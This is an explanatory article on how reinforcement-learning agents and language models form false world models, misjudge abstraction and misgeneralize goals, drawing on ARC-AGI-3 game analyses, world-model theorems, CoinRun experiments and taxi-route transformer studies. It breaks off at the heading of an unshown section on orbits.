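# Failure modes in reinforcement-learning agents: false world models, wrong levels of abstraction and reward that teaches nothing

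## The agents, the games and the three failures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system, called an agent, can learn to act from rewards. The agent repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action, and the environment changes in response. Now and then the agent receives a reward, a signal that marks an outcome as good. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, and more recently to train large language models to reason, write code and use tools.

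A reward marks an outcome but carries no information about why it happened. An agent can therefore finish a task with a wrong theory of how the task works, then fail at the next one. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on the ARC Prize *Blog* on 1 May 2026, named three versions of this problem. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, looked at how two language models played video games that neither had encountered before. The models built false theories from true observations, mistook new games for familiar ones, and won levels without getting better at the game. Reinforcement-learning researchers had encountered related forms of all three failures long before language models played games.

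### A small game

The field's vocabulary is easiest to learn from a very small game. A token stands on the third of six squares in a row. The sixth square is the exit, and the door in front of it is shut. The player has one button that moves the token one square left, one that moves it one square right, and one that opens the door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The level ends when the token enters the exit.

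A *state* is a full description of the game at one moment, here the token's square and the position of the door. With five squares outside the exit and two door positions, the game has ten states before the finish. An *action* is a button press. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next that an action causes. For example, pressing right on square four takes the token to square five, and pressing right on square five takes it to the exit if the door is open and does nothing if the door is shut. A *mechanic* is a single rule about transitions, such as what the third button does. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

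The *return* is the total reward over a run. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁ is the reward after the first action. The quickest win takes four presses (switch, right, right, right), and with γ = 0.9 it earns 0.9³, or about 0.73. A player who gets out on the tenth press earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Without the discount, both earn 1.

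A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. "If the door is shut, press the switch; otherwise go right" is a policy, and so is pressing buttons at random. Most of reinforcement learning is a search for policies with a high expected return.

An agent may also have a *world model*, which is whatever it uses to predict how its actions change the environment. Suppose an agent presses the third button once, sees the door open, and concludes that this button opens doors. That rule fits everything in the level, and the agent wins in four presses with the highest possible return. If the next level begins with the door already open and the agent presses the button first, as it did last time, it shuts itself in. Its world model was false from the start, but it could not have learned this from the first level's reward, because the true rule and the false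 one lead to the same four presses.

If the door looked the same open and shut, the agent could no longer determine the game's state from the current screen alone. Its policy would also need a memory of how many times the agent had pressed the switch.

### Learning by training and learning by reading

Some agents train while they play. Their policy is a neural network, which contains a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. After each run or every few steps, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more probable. In the door game, such an agent begins with random presses and eventually reaches the exit by chance. After many runs, it presses the switch and walks right almost every time. It may never represent anything like a sentence about what the button does.

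Tufa Labs' StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition that ARC Prize ran in July and August 2025, came out of this tradition. According to the foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a four-layer network learned by reinforcement to predict which actions would change the screen. This gave the agent something to learn from even when it wasn't close to winning. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The paper classes its method as informed search, meaning that the agent tried as much as it could in the hope of finding a winning combination.

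By contrast, the developer of a language-model agent trains it before the game, partly by reinforcement on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the answer, and then fixes its weights. During the game, software called the *harness* feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Because its weights no longer change, the model can improve only by using the text it can still read, which researchers call *in-context learning*. It loses any observation that drops out of that text unless it has made a note of it.

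*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. It tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persist from one stretch of context to the next. No weights are trained on the test games. One of Frieder's submissions does use reinforcement learning, but its weights were trained on recordings of earlier play, and the system loads them partway through the competition run.

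Reward means different things in these two designs. For an agent that trains while it plays, the reward is a number in an update rule, and it changes the policy whether or not the agent understands why it won. A language model with fixed weights receives the next level as more text in its input, which changes its later behaviour only to the extent that the model infers something from it. Both models in the May analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, played with fixed weights.

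### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, the set of games those models played, on 25 March. The first two ARC-AGI tests were static puzzles. The test-taker studied a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned one into the other, and applied it to a new grid. The third version replaced these puzzles with games, so the test-taker has to find the evidence by playing.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game may use up to five keys, an undo action, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, though an action can set off a short animation. ARC Prize's testing software identifies a state by the picture together with hidden variables, so in some games different states can look identical, as with the door that looks the same open and shut.

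The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to discover what counts as winning. The prompt for language models opens, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and adds little beyond how to send a move and that the model's whole reply will be returned to it on the next turn. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers received the same prompt and list of available actions, and that each had one attempt at each game.

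The designers also tried to remove cultural cues. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The games are named with four-character codes, such as ls20 or cd82, that give no clues about their content.

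Every game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and the designers accept that a player pressing at random will sometimes complete it. In ls20 the chance of that is 1 in 355. Later levels add mechanics that the player must combine with earlier ones, and they had to withstand a million steps of random play without a win. An easy first level is a good way to introduce a game, but it contributes to the failures in the May analysis because a player with a wrong theory of the game can pass it and reach a level where that theory fails.

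The full set has 135 games. Twenty-five are public demonstrations. Another 55 are semi-private, and ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models through the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of a leak. The last 55 are fully private, and the foundation uses them to score its prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level the first time they played it.

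### The score

ARC Prize scores a player by Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which compares the number of actions the player needed with the number a person needed. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without affecting its action count.

For a completed level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the player's count of actions. Then

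level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks the first-time players who finished the level by how few actions they took and uses the middle player's count, or the higher count if there are two middle players. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score (10/100)², or 1%. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. In official tests, a model couldn't take 100 actions on this level, because ARC Prize stops it at five times the baseline, which is 50 here. A completed level therefore scores at least about 4%.

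The score for a game is an average in which each level counts in proportion to its number:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + *n* × S*ₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*),

where S₁ is the score for level 1, *n* is the number of levels, and a level the player did not finish scores zero. A ceiling applies as well. However efficient the play, the game score cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels. In a game of six levels the weights add up to 21. A model that wins only level 1 can therefore get at most 1/21 of the game, about 4.8%, and if it took twice as many actions as the human baseline it gets a quarter of that, about 1.2%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

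The public game cd82, for example, has six levels. When OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) appeared in July, no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level, so none could have scored above 4.8% on the game.

These are the current rules, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* matches the April paper on the baseline, the weights and the ceiling. The paper's printed formula puts the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but its text and the current rules both set the maximum at 1.15. An earlier, stricter version used the second-best human player as the baseline and set the cap at 1.0, according to ARC Prize's change log. Both changes were made before the April paper or with it.

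Reports of "revised metrics" in September 2026 concern figures in OpenAI's announcement of the model GPT-6 Astra, not the formula for RHAE, which stayed the same. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, counted five figures that OpenAI changed after publishing the announcement. Fortune (2026) found that the ARC-AGI-3 figure had also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live version. OpenAI called such adjustments normal.

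### The analysis of 1 May 2026

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Those scores are now out of date. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the model reached 100% with a "provider adapter" and 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. The May analysis covers two models run with the standard harness in the spring of 2026, and its value now lies in the failures it identified.

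Under the scoring rules, if every semi-private game had exactly six levels, GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% would be equivalent to winning the first level at human pace in about five of the 55 games and winning nothing else. Opus 4.7's 0.18% would be equivalent to doing so in about two. The models may have won more levels at a slower pace, but either way they seldom got far beyond the tutorials.

ARC Prize read the runs themselves because a score that low doesn't show what went wrong. It collected 160 replays, each a record of every action and the model's stated reasoning. The replays came from the public games, which are easier than the games behind the two scores. For each game, someone wrote down a correct strategy to serve as the ground truth. ARC Prize then had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy step by step and mark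 where it went wrong. It pooled the results across games for each model and then across the two models, and people checked the findings by hand.

The written strategy is the strongest part of this method because it lets a reader of the trace tell a wrong belief from a clumsy move. The counting is weaker. ARC Prize calls one failure dominant and all three common, but it does not report how often each occurred or how often the human checkers overruled the coding agents. The analysis supports the claim that these failures happened, but provides much less evidence of their relative frequency.

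ARC Prize called the dominant failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model correctly identifies an action's immediate effect but does not work out what it is for. For instance, it identifies that a certain key rotates an object, but not that the rotation determines which side of the object will receive a new value, so it never turns the object to match the target before acting.

"Wrong Level of Abstraction From Training Data" is the title for runs in which a model mistook an unfamiliar game for one it knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. The model built a full theory of how to play from some resemblance on the screen, then spent its actions testing rules that the new game did not have.

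The remaining title, "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game", covers runs in which a model won a level but the win did not help it afterwards. In the cases ARC Prize describes, the early success hid a gap or distortion in the model's theory, and the model then planned level 2 from that theory with more confidence. The agent locked in behind its own door in the small game failed in the same way. All three titles can apply to one run, since a false world model may come from a mistaken analogy and persist because the first level rewarded it.

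The two models tended to fail in opposite ways. ARC Prize describes the difference in terms of *compression*, which means replacing a long record of observations with a short rule that accounts for them. Opus 4.7 compressed wrongly, in that it quickly settled on a false rule and acted on it vigorously. It was also quick to learn what individual actions did, which often got it through a short first level. GPT-5.5 failed to compress because it considered a wider range of ideas without turning any of them into a plan. It was more likely than Opus to state the right idea, but then it went on considering others. In the door game, a player like Opus would decide that the button opens doors and keep pressing it. A player like GPT-5.5 would mention that the button might be a switch, consider whether the door runs on a timer, and wander up and down the row.

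The evidence for the GPT-5.5 half of the contrast is less reliable. The model did not return its reasoning in ARC Prize's default tests, so the foundation ran it again in an "analysis mode" that prompts a model to explain how it interprets the game and what it plans to try next. The foundation did not need a second run to get Opus 4.7's reasoning. The analysis-mode prompt may well lead a model to list more interpretations than it otherwise would.

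## When success requires a correct model of the environment

An agent can win the first level of the door game while believing something false about the button. An agent that succeeds at a wide range of tasks can't be as wrong about its environment, and several recent theorems quantify how wrong it can be. These theorems require a stricter definition of a world model than "whatever the agent uses to predict".

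Researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an estimate of the environment's *transition probabilities*. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. A world model estimates each of these probabilities as P̂(s′|s,a), and its error is the difference between the estimate and the true value. In the door game, every transition probability is 0 or 1. For example, pressing right on square four leads to square five with probability 1. The estimates may be in a table, a network's weights or a page of notes.

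### The lamp

A hypothetical game has a row of seven squares, numbered from the left, with a piece on square 2, an exit on square 6 and a lamp above square 7. Button A moves the piece one square right. Button B moves it one square left, or nowhere if it is already on square 1. A player could think that A means "right" and B means "left", or that A means "toward the lamp" and B means "away from the lamp".

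Level 1 has five squares before the exit and two buttons, so it has ten transitions. Both theories predict all ten correctly. Even a player who tried both buttons on every square and remembered every result would have no evidence for one theory over the other, because both theories give that record a probability of 1. If the player prefers "right", the preference comes from outside the level, perhaps from other games in which buttons move things right.

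In level 2 the lamp hangs above square 1, the exit is still on square 6, and the piece starts on square 3. Pressing A should move the piece to square 4 if A means "right", or to square 2 if A means "toward the lamp". The player presses A and the piece moves to square 2, which rules out the theory that A means "right". That theory fit all ten transitions in level 1 but fits none of the ten in level 2.

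The theory that A means "right" is a *false world model*. It fits everything the agent has seen but makes wrong predictions about situations the agent will meet. For some situations, an *incomplete* model gives either no prediction or only a range of possible outcomes. A player who has never pressed B and knows they don't know what it does has an incomplete model and a good reason to press B, while a player with a false model has no such reason because nothing seems to be missing.

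ARC Prize's category "True Local Effect, False World Model" covers both incomplete and false models. In its example of the rotating object, an agent that doesn't know what the rotation is for has an incomplete model. The model becomes false if the agent expects its next action to have the same result whichever way the object faces.

### Wrong in detail, good enough to act on

Some wrong predictions do no harm. Suppose the lamp turns red or blue at random after every press, but the agent's model always predicts red. The model predicts about half of all screens wrongly, yet the agent plays as well as it would with a correct model.

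Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. A *value function* v assigns a number to each state, usually the return the agent can expect from there. Many planning methods improve these numbers step by step with what is called a Bellman update:

new value of s = average of [ r(s,a) + γv(s′) ],

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, the action a comes from the agent's policy, and the next state s′ comes from the environment or from a model of it. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

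Whether an inaccurate model gives the right updates depends on the choice of value functions. Suppose a button moves a piece either one square or three, with equal chances, but in the agent's model it always moves the piece two. The average advance is two squares in both cases, so if value rises by the same amount with each square, the model gives the right updates. Now suppose that only the square exactly two ahead has any value, say 1. The model gives an update of γ, but the correct update is 0 because one press never moves the piece there.

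Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. In an environment with ten states and three actions, the transition probabilities contain 270 free numbers. If a model must be value equivalent for three independent policies and five independent functions, at most 150 of these remain free under Grimm and colleagues' bound. With three independent policies and ten independent functions, none remain free and only the true model is left.

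An agent with limited capacity can benefit from ignoring details that don't affect its task. Grimm and colleagues proved that when no model in a class is fully accurate, the one that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even if another model in the class is. In their experiments on two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to fit transitions, especially when the models had to be small. They also suggest that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games using a model it learns. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), likewise argues that conventional methods may spend effort modelling things that are irrelevant to the task.

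If level 1 were the whole lamp game, "A means right" would be a good model, because every Bellman update on those five squares gives the same result as it would under the true model. The error matters only when the lamp moves. Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on where the agent goes next, and a player on level 1 of an unfamiliar game does not know that.

### A wrong goal, or poor planning

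An agent may model its environment well and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

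Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from capability failure, in which an agent in a new setting does nothing sensible. In their account, capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding what it rewards.

As in the lamp problem, "reach the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place in training, so agents earned the same reward for pursuing either. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

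The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide to its goal. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent collected coins that lay in its path and ran past the others, and its small lead may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the return from each state. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not it contained a coin. An actor following those estimates would have stopped at the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic was wrong about the reward, and the actor had a separate tendency to move right that the critic's error doesn't explain.

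A wrong goal is harder to distinguish from a false model in games like those of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover what counts as winning. Grimm and colleagues treat the reward as part of the model, so by their definition a player who thinks a level ends at the wall, when it ends at the coin, has a false model. That player could correct the model by experiment. The CoinRun agents could not correct their policy this way, because their networks had no memory and did not train on the test levels.

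Good play also takes planning. An agent may know what each button does without finding the sequence that wins, just as a chess beginner may know every rule and still lose quickly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can learn a world model and still fail because it plans badly. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a false model. Better evidence comes from asking the agent to predict the result of an action before it acts, as experiments on games, maps and physics have done.

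### Why competence at many goals requires a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it without representing it. *General agents need world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that this approach has a limit, because an agent that is good enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned its environment's transition probabilities, whatever its design or training.

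The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

The goals are built from simple pieces, such as reaching a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A tester can chain these pieces, as in "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", and join chains with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of pieces in its longest chain. The agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of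 the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues call this a *regret bound*, where regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible one.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The tester recovers a probability by giving the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose pressing a certain button in a certain state works 70% of the time, and the tester wants to find this number. The tester asks the agent to return to the state ten times and press the button each time, aiming for either at most r successes or more than r. The agent commits to one of the two with its first action. The tester then repeats the request with different values of r.

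With r = 6, "more than six" has a probability of about 0.65, so the best agent chooses it. With r = 7, "more than seven" has a probability of about 0.38, so the agent switches to "at most seven". The switch at 7 out of 10 gives the tester an estimate of 0.7 without the tester ever watching the button work. A failure rate of 0.5 would allow an agent to choose the worse option when the two probabilities are close, so its switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

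Goals with more attempts are deeper and give more precise estimates. For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a model accurate to about 0.07 if it achieves that rate on goals up to depth 1,001. For rare transitions, the bound on the absolute error is small, but the error may be large compared with the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about unlikely events.

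At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved separately that this isn't just a limitation of the method. They considered an agent that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve with its next action. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. It makes the same choice whether that action works 51% of the time or always, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the probability.

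Requiring the agent to be competent at *every* goal up to some depth is a strong condition, and Richens and colleagues tested what happens when it fails. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on different amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simplified version of the recovery method still estimated the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem would suggest. But twenty states is very few, and the researchers leave methods that scale further to future work.

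### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent "knows". The theorem still shows more than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, under which an agent that takes the same action in every state could count as a model of its environment.

A more serious objection, made in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026), is that the class of goals "feels unnatural" and that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. The objection is reasonable, because few real tasks involve pressing one button a hundred times and betting on the count, and an agent that wins such bets has practically been tested on the probability itself. The proof is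 still valid, but it leaves uncertain whether ordinary tasks, taken together, test an agent as thoroughly as these bets do.

Later work has weakened some of the other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that simpler goals suffice. These goals offer a choice between just two chains, such as "it works every time for r attempts" or "it fails every time for k attempts". He also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that knows nothing can toss a coin between two opposite goals and always achieve at least half the best success rate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allowed random choices, and required competence only on average, not at every goal. That brings the theory closer to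 real agents, which do badly at some things.

Cifuentes proved that his result holds even when the agent can't see the full state. He calls this "somewhat counterintuitive", since it covers an environment where every state looks the same. The result holds because his goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After its opening choice, the agent does best by moving at random, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might also break it.

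Nayebi states the tests in terms of observations and gets a weaker result. He constructs two environments with different probabilities in which the best agent makes the same bet on every test, so nobody could recover the probabilities from those bets. Recovering them becomes possible if the agent also has to compare each outcome with lotteries of known odds.

Even without the lotteries, Nayebi could prove that an agent needs memory that distinguishes histories requiring opposite predictions. The door looks the same open and shut, for example, but a confident prediction that is right after one press of the switch is wrong after two. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish these histories has to give the same answer after both. If every test uses such a pair, that agent falls short of the best possible agent by at least one half on average.

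Narrow tasks require much less knowledge of the environment. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about an unknown environment. With n states and m actions, it reveals n log₂ m bits, because it shows only which action is best in each state. For an environment the size of the one Richens and colleagues used, this is about 46 bits, while a full description takes 1,900 probabilities. The result assumes that all sets of transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, or at least that no action was favoured over another.

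A win on level 1 of a game is even narrower evidence, because it shows only one sequence of actions from one starting position. It gives no evidence about states the player never entered. A game whose levels run in one direction also violates the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between states its goals never test. Level 1 of the lamp game, for example, never tests what happens when the lamp is on the left.

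### When the environment changes

The theorems so far concern an agent that pursues new goals in a fixed environment, but moving the lamp changes the environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that agents that cope with this sort of change must have learned something about causes.

Richens and Everitt represent a world model as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which variables directly influence others, together with the probabilities of those influences. An experimenter changes the environment by intervening on a variable, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. Richens and Everitt showed that if an agent makes the best decision after every such intervention, and after every random mixture of them, its decisions determine the whole network of causes behind the outcome its reward depends on. The experimenter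 can recover this network by varying the mixture and finding where the agent's decision changes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the estimates are slightly off, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to make nearly optimal decisions after such interventions.

The lamp example shows why this takes causal knowledge. Suppose an agent watches someone else press A and has to predict which way the piece will go. As long as the lamp stays on the right, the agent can predict perfectly by always answering "right", without taking the lamp into account. If an experimenter keeps moving the lamp and the agent keeps predicting correctly, the agent must be treating the lamp's position as a cause of the movement.

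The agent in that example only predicts. Richens and Everitt's proof covers only tasks of this kind, such as classification and forecasting, in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to someone playing the lamp game. It also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in some finely balanced cases a cause makes no difference to the best decision and so can't be detected from the agent's behaviour.

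Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and concluded that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a lamp and a door always change colour in the same step. An agent can predict both colours perfectly, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing which one controls the other. But it needs to know this if the designer of the next level repaints the lamp by hand.

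## False world models in games, maps and physics

An agent that faces only a narrow range of goals can succeed with a false world model. Researchers have looked for such successes in language models playing unfamiliar games, in networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits, and in programs that play Atari games and Go. Showing that the model is false is usually the hard part, because a system with a good model can also fail by losing track of the current state or planning badly.

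### From an effect to a rule

In the game cd82, the player uses a container of paint to recreate a target picture shown in the top left of the screen. In the run that ARC Prize describes, Opus 4.7 found by step 4 that one action rotates the container, and by step 6 that another pours or dips paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the container the right way and then dip it to recreate the target. It scored 0% on the game.

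Suppose that in a simplified version of the game, the container can face four ways and always paints the side of the canvas it faces. After a few presses, the player can truthfully write "this key turns the container" and "that key pours paint", but each note describes only what happened in the state where the player pressed the key. To predict the next pour, the player also needs to know that the paint lands on whichever side the container faces. No single press reveals this, so the player has to pour, turn the container, pour again and compare the results.

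Even with that rule, the player doesn't know what to paint, and has to guess that the picture in the corner is the goal and work backwards from it. If the left side of the picture is red, the left side of the canvas needs red paint, so the container has to face left before the player pours.

Opus may not have noticed that direction matters, which would mean its model of the buttons was incomplete, or it may have ignored the picture, which would mean its model of the reward was incomplete. It may also have understood both and still planned badly. ARC Prize's account of the run doesn't show which of these problems held Opus back. A more direct test would have been to ask the model before each pour where the paint would land.

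In cn04, Opus had correctly worked out by step 23 that it should rotate a piece and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was the wrong goal, and by step 60 it was treating changes in the top row of the screen as progress. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a press account of the analysis, describes this as tracking a progress bar that didn't exist. The game gives no reward until the level ends, so a player needs its own way to tell whether it is getting closer.

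ARC Prize chose both runs as illustrations and interpreted them using what Opus wrote, which may differ from what determined its moves. A score of zero on cd82 isn't a fixed limit, since a model has solved the game under a different harness.

### A street map learned from taxi directions

Researchers can test for a false model more easily when they know the whole environment and choose all the training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or southwest. The training data did not include the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

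The researchers built three sets of routes from the same map and trained a separate network on each. The sets contained 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million paths that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to mimic traffic, and 91 million random walks.

All three networks scored very well on the usual tests. The turn they ranked highest was almost always legal. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of pairs. The researchers also fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a fact from a network's internal activity. It correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

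Vafa and colleagues used a variant of Connect-4 to show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a program has an accurate world model. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the position and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may differ greatly and still allow the same next moves, so a test has to look at longer sequences of moves to tell whether a program distinguishes them.

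Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole continuations of a route. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should accept the same continuations after both, which they call *sequence compression*. If two routes lead to different places and a continuation is legal from only one of them, the network should accept it after the route that leads there and reject it after the other. They call this *sequence distinction*. A network counted as accepting a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%. On compression, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50.

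The researchers also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. Their algorithm added a false street only when no real one could account for a route. The resulting map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain these distortions.

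The researchers also tested the networks on detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if a road were closed. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path network's rate of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk network did far better, with 97% valid routes when half the turns were replaced and 74% when three-quarters were. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

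Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion for the random-walk network. They found a pattern in its internal activity for nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from these patterns with at least 90% accuracy. The patterns also carried information about the streets. For 76.6% of streets, when they inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other.

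A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Beckmann and colleagues also replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from that intersection. When they inserted patterns for random intersections instead, it did so in only 8%.

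Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position on it. The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersection patterns into a few hundred dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the true position weakens, an overlapping one replaces it, and the network picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Training contained almost no rides like this. Rides in the map-drawing test began a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes and made its errors later, in the continuation.

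| Training routes | Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | Distinction, share of differences found (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The reply's defence holds only for the network in the bottom row. For the two networks trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues' measurements support the original verdict. The earlier probe did well on these two, but it counted moments in rides, so a network can score well on it by tracking the busiest intersections. The later figures count intersections instead.

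Even for the random-walk network, losing its place may not fully explain the failures. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move, success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the rides still failed, although the correction gave the network its position. The dispute does establish that a map drawn from a network's routes can't show whether the network has a bad map or has a good one and gets lost. Both problems cause wrong predictions, but a network that gets lost needs practice on long rides, while one with a bad map needs to see more of the city.

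### Orbits without gravity

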